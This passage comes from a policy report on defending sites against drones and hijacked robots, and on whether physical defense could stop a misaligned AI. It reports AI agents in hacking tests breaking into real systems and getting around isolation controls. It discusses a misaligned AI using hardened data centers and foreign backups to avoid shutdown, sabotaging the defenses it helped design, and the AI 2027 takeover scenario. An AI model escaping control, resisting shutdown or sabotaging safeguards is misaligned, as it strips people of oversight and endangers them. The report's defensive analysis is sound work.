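| Badge or door code | Only partly | A robot can carry a stolen badge |
| Checking that a visitor is a living person | Yes, unless robots also work there | A robot has no pulse or living face |
| Warnings, visible guards and the threat of arrest | No | They assume fear |
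| Tear gas and pepper spray | No | They assume eyes and lungs |
| Gunfire | Less reliably | A robot doesn't bleed, but bullets can break its motors, battery or sensors |

Checking that a visitor is a living person is cheap and works very well today, because a humanoid robot at the gate of a power station would attract attention at once. The check will become less useful as companies hire out humanoids for cleaning and deliveries. A site could keep it partly useful by closing a few areas, such as the control room, to all robots.

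### Robots as guards

The best evidence that a robot can hold a position comes from the same brigade that took the surrender in 2025. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), one armed ground robot, priced at $10,000 to $30,000, defended an intersection against Russian attacks for 45 days. Washington Monthly says the operators sat about 4 km away and serviced the robot periodically. One account places this in the summer and the other at the end of the year, and both seem to rely on the brigade for their information.

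Drones helped the robot by watching the area continuously and showing its operator where to aim. The task was also simpler in one way than civilian guarding, because almost anyone approaching was an enemy, whereas civilian guards mostly meet employees, drivers and people who are lost. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Ukraine's armed robots also patrol roads and help to counterattack soldiers who slip through the lines.

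Israel had placed remote-controlled gun turrets, operated by soldiers, along its fence with Gaza. On October 7, 2023, Hamas used small drones to knock out turrets, cameras and communications towers, and the remaining soldiers could not stop the attackers from crossing. A turret gives steady coverage of one strip of ground, but it can't move, and many turrets may depend on the same few towers.

Unarmed patrol robots have a modest record. In 2023 New York's police tried a wheeled robot with cameras in the Times Square subway station. The mayor said it cost about $9 an hour to lease. It couldn't climb stairs, officers accompanied it, and the police ended the trial within months. Sentry drones, which wait in a box and take off when an alarm sounds, look more promising. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018 and report that the drone often arrives first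 and sometimes shows that no officer is needed.

False alarms may limit patrol robots more than price does. American police have long found that well over 90% of burglar alarms are false. If a robot reports every fox and plastic bag, guards who have checked 50 false alarms will probably be slower to check the next one. A sentry drone helps because someone can look through its camera before sending a patrol.

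People still have to talk to strangers and judge their intentions, inspect unusual cargo, and repair the robots. In most places, people also have to decide whether to use force.

### An example: guarding an industrial site

Suppose a square industrial site is 2 km on each side, so its fence is 8 km long. Sensors on the fence raise an alarm when something crosses it. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes five employees at $60,000 each, or $300,000 per year.

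With people alone, the site has 12 guards on duty: three at the gates, one in the control room and eight in four cars that circle the fence at 10 km/h. With robots, eight patrol robots circle at 5 km/h while two more charge. Each robot costs $9 an hour, or about $79,000 a year. Four sentry drones cost $100,000 a year each. Three guards stay at the gates, two watch the screens, and the rest wait in one or two cars. All cars drive to alarms at 30 km/h.

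| | People alone | Robots and one car | Robots and two cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on duty | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Cost per year | $3.6 million | $3.3 million | $3.9 million |
| Time between patrols at any point | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| First camera at an alarm | Within 2 minutes | Within 1 minute | Within 1 minute |
| First guards at an alarm | Within 2 minutes | Within 4 minutes | Within 3 minutes |

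Robots save the site about 8 percent if it keeps only one car, but guards then take up to twice as long to arrive. With two cars, the robots cost more than they save. The robots' main benefits are that the site sees an intruder earlier and fewer guards risk driving into an explosion.

The result also depends on false alarms. If each of the eight moving robots raises three a day and each alarm takes five minutes to check, the operators spend a total of two hours a day on them. If a windy night brings three an hour from each robot, checking them occupies both operators full time, and a real alarm has to wait.

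None of these teams is fast enough if the target is close to the fence. A ground robot moving at 15 km/h could reach a fuel tank 250 meters inside in one minute. A ditch or wall around the tank that delayed the robot for another four minutes would give any of the three teams time to arrive. The barrier would also delay the patrol robots, which are already inside the fence, if someone hijacked them.

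## Hardening sites and recovering from hits

No defense stops every drone or robot, so a site also has to limit the damage from those that get through. Suppose interceptors stop 90 of 100 drones, and concrete makes nine of the other ten hits harmless, so only one drone does serious damage. Without the concrete, the interceptors would have to stop 99 of the 100 to get the same result, and the last few are the most expensive to stop.

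Camouflage and decoys, unlike concrete, have to fool the attacker's eyes or software, so they may become less useful as AI gets better at recognizing objects.

### What each measure stops and costs

Nets and cages are among the cheapest protections. They catch a small attack drone before it touches the target, and both armies in Ukraine have used them successfully. Pettyjohn and Campbell say nets and cages are less effective against dropped bombs. A net that stops an FPV drone would probably not stop a 200 kg Shahed.

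Sandbags, earth banks and stone-filled wire baskets stop fragments and some of the blast, but drones can fly in over the top. Hangars protect aircraft from a direct hit, though they may fail against a large group of drones. A reinforced concrete shelter at a Ukrainian substation costs $2.4 to $3.1 million, according to Kyiv Post. Burying a whole substation costs tens of millions.

Spacing equipment out keeps one explosion from destroying two pieces. This costs little beyond the extra land at a new site but is rarely possible at an old one, and it gives the defender a larger area to guard. Army units can also keep moving, but this slows their operations and makes them harder to supply.

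Ukraine has used wooden decoys to draw expensive Russian weapons away from real equipment. To fool better sensors, a decoy must also imitate the real equipment's heat, radar and radio signals, which makes it more expensive. Decoys suit equipment that moves. They would do little to protect a power station, because its location has been on public maps for decades.

Spare equipment and repair crews shorten outages but don't prevent damage. One spare can cover many sites if they use the same type of equipment.

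### Ukraine's substations

Substations contain transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances and then enter homes, and large ones take months to replace. Since 2023 Ukraine has protected them at three levels. The Public's *Ukraine has not concluded any new agreements to protect its energy sector* describes the first level as sandbags and similar barriers against fragments, and the second as concrete shells that can withstand drones but not a direct hit from a powerful missile. The third level is meant to stop missiles, but it is unclear how many of these structures Ukraine has finished.

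The concrete shells have worked well against drones. By October 15, 2025, Russia had destroyed one transformer among the 74 protected facilities, using a heavy missile. Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025) bases its percentage on this count. The figure is the share of protected facilities that survived, and Russia may never have hit some of them, so it doesn't measure how often the concrete stopped a hit.

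Reports of repeated hits are better evidence. The head of the agency that built many of the shelters said there were up to 12 direct Shahed hits on some days without the loss of a transformer, according to NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations, plans protection for 120 more*. RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026) reports that the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said some shelters had withstood up to 20. Both men are responsible for the program and so have a reason to praise it, but a destroyed transformer is hard to hide from the people who lose power.

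By October 30, 2026, 235 transformers had concrete shelters. Shmyhal said Russia had damaged only one piece of sheltered equipment in six months, according to 24 Канал's *Росія атакувала енергетику понад 350 разів* (2026). But LB.ua reported that in September and October alone, Russia hit more than 800 pieces of equipment at substations and power plants, about 350 of them beyond repair.

Texty's *Як Росія намагається зруйнувати енергосистему України* (2026) found that Russia had widened its targets to include smaller substations and even power lines. These had rarely been worth attacking before, because a missile could cost more than the target, but jet-powered drones are cheaper. Using public reports, Texty counted 76 strikes on energy sites in August, 93 in September and 227 in October. Its total of 320 for September and October is close to the minister's "over 350", which makes both figures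 more believable.

A smaller substation serves fewer people, so the shelters probably still reduced the harm from each hit, but the increase in hits offset some of that reduction. According to *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026), the grid operator had extended round-the-clock power cuts to most regions by December 4. Russia was also hitting power plants with ballistic missiles that Ukraine could rarely stop, so the power cuts don't prove that the shelters failed.

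Shelters also take a long time to build, and the agency needed two years for its first 46. Workers have to switch off the equipment during construction, so the grid operator, Ukrenergo, protected the substations on its main long-distance routes first, as hromadske's *Over half of Ukrenergo's facilities shielded from drone attacks* explains. Progress elsewhere depended on who was in charge. Focus's *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (2026) found that one region had finished none of its 26 planned shelters, in a program worth 1.8 billion hryvnias, or roughly $40 million.

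Burial protects better but takes even longer. By February 2026 Ukrenergo had moved one substation into an underground bunker and started on a second, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*. Burying all of its nearly 100 key substations would cost about $2 billion even at $20 million each, compared with the roughly $300 million it had spent on concrete for more than half of its transformers.

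### The Chernobyl shelter

On February 14, 2025, a drone blew a hole in the roof of the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch over the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in *Update 280* (2025) that fires inside the structure smouldered for more than two weeks.

No radiation escaped. Workers finished temporary repairs in October, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA to conduct safety assessment of new containment at Chornobyl NPP* (2025). But after a full inspection, the IAEA concluded that the arch had "lost its primary safety functions", including its ability to confine radioactive material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Raises Concerns About Safety at Chernobyl* reports that the load-bearing structure and the monitoring systems had no permanent damage.

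The Chernobyl arch cost €1.5 billion (Dalton, 2025, *IAEA Says Chernobyl Shelter Lost Primary Safety Functions Following Drone Strike*). Its designers planned for dust and weather, not weapons. One drone hit it without immediate harm to the public, but ten months later the arch still couldn't do its main job. A defender who ranked sites only by possible deaths or power cuts would have given the arch far too low a priority.

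### Data centers in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near a third center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon confirmed all three cases, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The company described structural damage and power loss, as Fortune (2026) reported, and some equipment also suffered water damage.

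The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites Reuters as calling the Emirates attack the first known military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data center. Drones disrupted Amazon's service in Bahrain again later that month. On April 30 Amazon said restoring service in the Emirates would take several more months, according to Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

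Customers could recover long before the buildings are repaired. Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’* reports that Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. A bank with an up-to-date copy of its systems elsewhere might need only hours. Cloud companies already spread each region over several sites so that one can fail without stopping the service. This protects against fires and power failures, which seldom affect two sites at once. But an attacker can deliberately hit two, so the spare copy should be in a different country.

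### Choosing what to harden

A defender can rank equipment by how much harm its loss would do, how long it would take to replace, and how much of its work nothing else could take over. For a power grid, multiplying these gives the number of person-days without electricity. The numbers below are made up.

| Equipment | People served | Days to replace | Share nothing else can supply | Person-days lost |
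|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer, no spare | 200,000 | 180 | 25% | 9 million |
| Large transformer, spare in storage | 200,000 | 20 | 25% | 1 million |
| A small town's only transformer | 20,000 | 60 | 100% | 1.2 million |
| Long-distance power line | 200,000 | 3 | 25% | 150,000 |

The large transformer without a spare ranks first by a wide margin. If it has a spare, the small town's only transformer ranks slightly above it, even though the town's transformer serves a tenth as many people. The power line ranks last because crews can repair it in days. It also runs for hundreds of kilometers, which is too long to cover with a roof.

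The defender should adjust the ranking for where and when the power would fail, because a day without power does more harm in a hospital than in an office, and more in January than in May. The defender should also divide the harm that protection would prevent by its cost, and update the ranking when the attacker changes targets.

Ukraine has unusually large spare capacity because it inherited a grid built for about three times its present consumption. In a November 2025 interview, Ukrenergo's former head, Volodymyr Kudrytsky, argued that the 70 or so transformers then in shelters could carry all or nearly all of the country's winter demand, even if Russia destroyed every other one (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity*, 2025). He was defending his own record, and total capacity doesn't help a city whose local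 lines and substations are broken. Most countries have less spare capacity, so they would have to shelter a larger share of their transformers.

### Interceptors, shelters or spares

Suppose a grid has ten large transformers at ten distant sites and $30 million to spend on protecting them for one winter. The other assumptions are:

- An attacker sends 100 Shaheds at each site over the winter, and the existing defense stops 90 percent.
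- One leaker in 20 destroys an unsheltered transformer. The rest miss it or do damage that crews can quickly repair.
- A new transformer takes 180 days to arrive. A spare costs $10 million and takes 20 days to install.
- A shelter costs $3 million and stops 95 percent of the hits that would otherwise destroy the transformer.
- If the money goes to interceptors, $14 million pays for radars and crews and $16 million buys 4,000 interceptors, or four for each attacking drone. The crews have to launch all four without waiting to see what the existing defense misses.

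With no extra spending, each drone has a 0.5 percent chance of destroying a transformer (0.1 × 0.05). A site attacked by 100 drones has a 39 percent chance of losing its transformer (1 − 0.995^100). On average, the ten sites together lose 3.9 transformers and 710 days of service.

| Use of the $30 million | Transformers lost | Days of lost service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 710 |
| Interceptors that each succeed 60% of the time | 0.13 | 23 |
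| The same interceptors, but a fifth of the drones come in bad weather or undetected | 1.0 | 188 |
| Interceptors that each succeed 24% of the time | 1.5 | 277 |
| Ten shelters | 0.25 | 44 |
| Three spares | 3.9 | 267 |

Interceptors do best if they succeed 60 percent of the time, the rate Zelenskyy gave, and nothing grounds them. If they succeed only 24 percent of the time, the rate per flight implied by Ukraine's February figures, the grid loses about six times as many days as it would with shelters. Shelters are the safer purchase because they work in fog and don't depend on a crew, and they last for years, while the crews will have used up the interceptors by spring. But interceptors also protect everything else at the site and perhaps the people living nearby, which the table doesn't include.

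The comparison favors shelters by assuming that the attacker keeps aiming at transformers after they are under concrete, which Russia didn't do. It also leaves out the time needed to build the shelters, so a defender who waits until the attacks begin may have to rely on interceptors and spares.

Spares look much better when the grid has 100 sites and expects a single attack. If an attacker destroys two transformers, the grid loses 360 days of service without spares and 40 with them. Ten shelters would save nothing if the attacker chose two of the 90 sites without them. Spending on interceptors would come to $300,000 per site, about the cost of keeping one guard on duty around the clock for a year. A country worried mainly about a lone person misusing AI should therefore probably buy spares first, while one expecting a long campaign by a state should also shelter its most important transformers.

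### When repair falls behind

Repair crews can restore service quickly. Ukrainian crews reconnected 3.1 million consumers in February 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026), though the total may include some households more than once. But the amount of work crews can do each week is limited. Russia damaged about 350 pieces of equipment beyond repair in two months, or roughly 40 a week. If Ukraine could replace 30 a week, the shortfall would grow by ten a week and reach 120 after 12 weeks.

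In that example, a defense that prevented another quarter of the losses would let the crews keep up. Better interception and faster repair therefore complement each other, and a fairly small improvement in either can stop the power cuts from getting longer.

In November, Russia was hitting some equipment again before crews had finished repairing it, according to Mukhina's *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (2026). It struck energy sites more than 40 times in the first three days of December, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці за перші три дні зими* (2026). Shmyhal also accused Russia of targeting the repair crews. Crews need their own air defense and shelters, because spare transformers are of little use if nobody can safely install them.

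### What concrete can't protect

People can't live in bunkers for long. Ukrainians shelter in metro stations during raids, which works because distant sensors give them time to get there. A crowd leaving a stadium might have a minute's warning of an FPV drone and nowhere to go. Cities can add shelters, strengthen hospitals and keep emergency generators, but streets, markets and schools will stay exposed. Preventing and intercepting attacks matters more for those places than hardening them.

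Hardening a data center raises a different problem because it also protects whatever AI runs inside. If that AI were misaligned, the concrete, guards and backup generators would make it harder for a government to stop it by force. Backup copies in other countries, which helped Amazon's customers recover, could also let the AI keep running elsewhere.

Owners can reduce this risk by installing a manual power cutoff that authorized people can reach without relying on the building's computers. It would have to disconnect the generators and batteries as well as the grid. The cutoff would need its own guards, since an attacker who reached it could shut down the data center without a drone.

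## Keeping robots and defensive weapons under their owners' control

Fences, radars and concrete shells help little when the attacking machine is a delivery robot that the site owns or a driverless car that the city allows on every street, because such a machine may already be beside the people it could hurt. A robot that starts three meters from a person and moves at 1.5 meters per second leaves two seconds to react.

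Staff could probably deal with one hijacked robot by switching it off or shutting a door. They would have far more trouble if every robot of the same model attacked people at the same time. Hijacking, one of the four ways an AI could get hardware, endangers a whole country only at that scale. The most direct way to hijack that many robots is through the system their manufacturer uses to send out software updates.

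### RAND's warning

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, warns that a single software update could turn millions of robots to hostile use. Its main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Such an AI could help an attacker find a flaw that many robots share, and then direct the robots without a human operator for each. The study does not cover robots that an enemy state builds and sends into a war.

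The likely harm depends on the attacker. A lone criminal might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone without going near the victim. An organized group might carry out several attacks with many casualties. In the worst cases, a state or a misaligned AI with similar abilities attacks a whole country at once.

Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the neighboring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks in the area, while other vehicles block the highways and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs might be slow if the people who knew how to do the work had lost their jobs to robots.

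The scenario is an illustration with no probability attached, and some parts would be much harder to carry out than others. An attacker who controlled enough vehicles would need nothing else to block roads. But the deadliest part would require someone to obtain and load a large amount of explosives, which gives police and cargo inspectors a chance to stop it.

### Flaws in robots already on sale

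In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four models from Unitree, a Chinese maker of relatively cheap humanoid and four-legged robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker within short radio range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby without the attacker's help. A British police force was testing one of the affected models.

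The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. It also said that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only with the user's permission, according to the technology site Pandaily. Staying offline gives little protection against this flaw, because the attack didn't need the internet.

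Unitree responded better the next year. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes new flaws that the researcher Olivier Laflamme found in the company's G1, a $20,000 humanoid that weighs about 40 kg. Unitree fixed the part of the problem on its own servers within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The flaws inside the robot take longer to fix. Laflamme tested the attack on only two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far it would spread in a warehouse with dozens.

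Researchers study Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get, so the lack of similar reports about a more expensive robot is poor evidence that it is safer.

### AI agents that broke into other systems

Skilled people found these flaws, but two disclosures in the summer of 2026 suggest that AI could do more of the work of breaking into a robot maker's computers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The models were told to break into a fictional target and believed they were offline, but a mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006. In one, the model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about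 an hour. At least one of them, a security company's scanner, installed it automatically, much as a robot installs an update. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-in.

OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them, compromised an internal server that supplies software, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Stanciuc describes both cases as breakouts, but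 by Anthropic's account its models used a connection that was already open.

No robots were involved, and the models were trying to pass a test. Anthropic's models also relied on basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords, that a careful robot maker would avoid. But an update server is also a computer, and it would be unwise to assume that only an expert human team could break into one.

### Which safeguards survive a hostile update

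Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards as a pyramid with three levels. The base is safe design, so a robot that breaks down moves somewhere harmless and waits. The middle level is security against hacking and tampering. The top is law, including liability for makers, compulsory standards and a few bans.

The hardest attacker to guard against is one who controls the maker's update system and can send out software that looks genuine. Such an attacker can quickly remove any rule that the robot's own software enforces.

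One proposal is to require wired updates, so that a robot accepts new software only while parked and plugged into an authorized charging station. This would cause little disruption in a warehouse, where robots have to charge anyway, though a car or farm drone far from a station would wait longer for an urgent fix. The rule would stop strangers from sending software by radio, but not an attacker inside the maker's system, whose update would arrive through the same cable as a legitimate one.

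Owners could add a delay and a second approval to software updates. If a maker with a million robots updated 10,000 of them and waited a week before updating the rest, an update that caused trouble immediately would reach only 1 percent of the fleet. Malicious software that stayed inactive for more than a week would still reach the other robots, so somebody independent of the maker would also have to inspect each update.

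A ban on receiving radio signals, except over an encrypted channel from an authorized controller, would probably have blocked the 2025 attack on Unitree's robots. It would annoy people who command a household robot by phone, and delivery drones and driverless cars would lose live traffic and weather data. It would offer little protection against a hostile update, which can be installed without the radio and could change who counts as an authorized controller.

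Safe-shutdown receivers would let the authorities stop a robot with an emergency signal. The robot would go to a safe place and wait, giving first priority to avoiding people and second to avoiding important infrastructure. The receiver should be cheap, but anyone who stole the codes could halt a city's driverless vehicles. The robot also needs working software to find a safe place, and the attacker may have replaced that software.

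A shutdown receiver would survive a malicious update if it had its own circuit for cutting power to the motors and no update could change that circuit. Cutting power suits a wheeled robot, which stops, but a drone would fall, and a car would need brakes that engage when the power goes out. Someone other than the maker should also hold the shutdown codes, because an attacker who took over the maker's systems might otherwise lock everyone out of the shutdown.

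Vermeer and colleagues also suggest transmitters that warn robots away from places such as refineries, and beacons that report each robot's location and status. Both help with a malfunctioning robot, but hostile software could ignore the warning and send a false status.

Limits on a robot's speed and force still hold after an attacker takes over its software if they come from small motors or low gears, but not if they are software settings. They make some robots slower and others useless, since a robot that lifts patients has to be strong. They also help least with the most dangerous machines, such as cars, because few people would buy a car too slow to be dangerous. A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 3,000 times the roughly 45 joules of a 40 kg humanoid walking at 1.5 meters per second.

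Least functionality, an idea from computer security, means that a robot has only the parts its job requires and that somebody has to justify any addition. A hacked robot vacuum can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. This safeguard holds up better than the others against a malicious update because software can't add physical parts. It may also be the most expensive, since a company that wanted one humanoid for ten jobs would have to buy several specialized machines. It also can't remove dangers that come with the job, such as the weight of a delivery truck.

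The last proposal would keep general AI out of a robot's controller. Narrow software would steer the robot, although a general AI could help develop that software. The robot would be less able to attempt unfamiliar tasks, which is much of the appeal of new robots, and some companies are moving in the opposite direction. In August 2026, Anthropic began offering laboratories and manufacturers early access to a shared specification that lets AI agents operate equipment such as robotic arms. A hostile update could also install a general AI, unless the robot's computer was too small to run it. If the computer was too small, the attacker would need either a radio link, which defenders can jam, or a simpler program on board.

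Most of the safeguards that survive are physical, so makers can't easily add them to robots they have already sold. This supports Vermeer and colleagues' argument for acting now, while designs and standards are still easy to change.

### The trouble with bans

Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broad bans would work. The abilities that make a robot dangerous are mostly the ones that make it useful, so few bans, if any, would avoid giving up something useful, and people would have to agree that the loss was worth it. Malicious builders would ignore a ban, legitimate companies might follow its wording while avoiding its purpose, and inspectors could not check millions of machines. Vermeer and colleagues therefore favor rules based on where a robot is used. For example, a cleaning robot would be allowed in an ordinary office but not in a military command center. One exception is that they would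 ban armed, generally capable robots in all civilian settings.

The United States has since tried a different kind of ban. On July 28, 2026, the FCC (2026), the American communications regulator, added foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The ban covers new versions of these robots. Chinese companies have about 85 percent of the world humanoid market, according to the Associated Press's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here’s why* (2026). RAND had warned that dependence on Chinese robots could make spying and sabotage easier.

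Robots with earlier approvals remain legal, and a waiver lets them receive software updates until January 1, 2029, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Makers can therefore still send software to the foreign robots already in the country. The waiver is reasonable because known flaws would go unfixed without updates, but it shows how little a ban can do about machines people already own. The ban also depends on where a robot comes from rather than what it can do, so an American humanoid with the same flaws could still go on sale.

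### Who decides to fire

Defensive weapons raise the same problem of control, and they are already armed. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues that the need for speed will gradually push people out of the decision to fire. Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He thinks most officers want to keep people involved, but if an enemy's weapons react faster, even if their decisions are worse, an army may have to match their speed or lose. He compares this to stock trading, where programs trade within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes, except that no one can suspend a battle the way an exchange can suspend trading.

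He expects the change to take decades for warfare as a whole, but it has already happened in missile defense. Since at least the 1980s, some countries have had systems that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically once people switch that mode on. Kallenborn notes in *Swords and Shields* that armies have typically used autonomous weapons for this sort of close defense.

The main argument for automatic fire is that a crew may have only a few seconds for each drone in a large attack. Mistakes also tend to do less harm than they would with an offensive weapon, because drones carry no crew and a wrong shot often just wastes an interceptor. People make mistakes too, as when the crew at Tower 22 dismissed a real drone on the radar.

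The case for human approval is that some mistakes are much worse than a wasted interceptor. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Software can fail when a situation differs from its training data, and Kallenborn warns that an enemy could manipulate autonomous weapons into firing on their own side.

A person may notice that something makes no sense. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have been much larger. But Petrov had time to think. Someone with three seconds to respond to a target labeled "hostile" will probably just press the button, so requiring their approval delays the response without adding much judgment.

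The right choice also depends on how many harmless aircraft are nearby. Suppose an airport has 100,000 flights and ten hostile drones a year, and its software mistakes one aircraft in 10,000 for a drone. Even if the software identified all ten drones, it would also mistake ten aircraft for drones, so half of its automatic shots would be at planes with people aboard. The same software might be acceptable over a closed military zone with almost no friendly aircraft.

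American policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Scharre notes that many officers believe in keeping humans "in the loop", but this isn't an official rule. The standard in the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review many new autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or field them. Supervised systems that protect an occupied base or vehicle from very sudden or very large attacks are exempt from this review, and most defenses against drones fit that description.

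By the end of 2025, governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty to ban them. The law of war still requires commanders to distinguish civilians from military targets, even when software fires the weapon. Among American police, only officers with special training may disable a drone, which seems to leave little room for automatic fire over a city.

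A workable compromise is for people to authorize automatic fire in advance. A commander could allow it for one hour, in one closed area, against small objects that match known drones, with a limit of 50 shots before somebody has to renew the authorization. The shot limit would reduce the damage if the software malfunctioned. It could also leave the site undefended if 60 real drones came, so the crew would have to be ready to renew the authorization within seconds.

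### When many defenses fail together

A shared component can disable many defenses at once, even if nobody intends it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew it within 90 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand. Air defenses can't wait for such repairs during an attack. A communications supplier can have a similar effect. Problems with Starlink interrupted some Ukrainian interceptor crews twice in 2026.

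Buying from two suppliers helps, but only if every site gets equipment from both. Suppose 100 sites each have five interceptors for every attacking drone, and each interceptor succeeds 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that all of one supplier's interceptors stop working and 100 drones attack the weakest site.

| Arrangement | Sites left with no interceptors | Drones that get through at the weakest site |
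|---|---|---|
| One supplier for all sites | 100 | 100 |
| Two suppliers, each equipping half the sites | 50 | 100 |
| Two suppliers at every site | 0 | About 10 |

Before the failure, about one drone in 100 would have got through. Ten is much worse, but guns and concrete might handle that many. The drawback is that every site needs two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training. The suppliers must also be independent, because two brands of interceptor that use the same guidance chip or satellite link can still fail together.

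A shared AI model creates the same risk. If the model fails to recognize one kind of drone, an attacker who discovers this can use that drone against every site that relies on the model. A misaligned model could hold its fire at every site at once, or could have weakened the defenses earlier while helping to design them.

For high-stakes warnings, Scharre recommends cross-checks by independent algorithms trained on independent data. Suppose two independent programs each recognize 95 percent of hostile drones and each mistake 1 percent of harmless objects for drones. If the weapon fires automatically only when both programs identify a drone, it fires at about 90 percent of the drones and one in 10,000 harmless objects. If either program can alert the crew, they receive alerts for 99.75 percent of the drones and about 2 percent of the harmless objects. A site could use both rules, with automatic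 fire when both programs identify a drone and a human decision when only one does. The benefit disappears if both programs learned from the same pictures and make the same mistakes.

Command networks are harder to duplicate because their value comes from sharing. In the earlier example, 100 sites share 503 interceptors, so if the network that coordinates them fails, each site has only about five. Splitting the sites into ten separate networks of ten would cost about $18 million more, but the failure of one network would then affect only ten sites. Each site would still need a radar and some guns that its crew can operate when the network is down.

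## Judging whether physical defense would stop a misaligned AI

Separate networks and independent suppliers keep a defense working when something fails, but the defense still has to be strong enough to win. The argument that physical defense could stop a misaligned AI from taking power by force has five premises:

1. The AI needs machines to win by force.
2. The defenders have AI about as capable as the attacker.
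3. The defenses are in place before the attack.
4. The attacker doesn't control the defenses.
5. The defenses keep pace as the attacker gets more and better machines.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent. But they are linked, because if the defenders trust the wrong AI, that mistake could make every premise except the first false.

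Even if all five hold, the conclusion applies only to an AI that uses force, because interceptors would not stop one that gained power by winning people's trust.

### How people lose in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has two endings. In the worse one, a fictional American company finds signs that its best AI is misaligned but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI designs a successor that serves the first AI's goals, and by the end of 2027 senior officials rely on the successor's advice. According to the forecast, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control, and nobody has fired a shot by then.

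In 2028 the American AI persuades the armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments waive regulations in special zones where AI runs the factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. By 2029 the two countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, and bird-sized drones that hunt the insects. The AIs then arrange a peace treaty that is really a deal between themselves. In mid-2030 the new AI they designed together kills most people within hours, using biological weapons that have already infected them. Drones kill the few survivors, such as those in bunkers and on submarines.

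Drone defense alone would change this ending very little. If 1 percent of the world's people, about 80 million, survived the pathogens, good interceptors might protect some of them for a while. But interceptors need crews, electricity and spare parts, and a country that had lost 99 percent of its workers could hardly supply them. Bunkers and stored food would probably keep people alive longer than interceptors would.

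The AI in this story needs robots mainly to replace human workers. According to a summary of *AI 2027*, it releases the bioweapon only after factories have built enough robots. The first premise is therefore true, because the AI does need machines, but that doesn't help defenders much. The important machines are factory robots that governments asked for, and air-defense crews wouldn't shoot at them.

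Drone defense would matter much more if people also had good protection against disease. If nine in ten people survived the AI's pathogens, the AI would have to fight billions of survivors with machines, and each drone the defenders stopped would make that harder.

### Buterin's case for defense

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people's chances are better than in that forecast. He objects that the leading AI in the forecast gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though cancer and aging are cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

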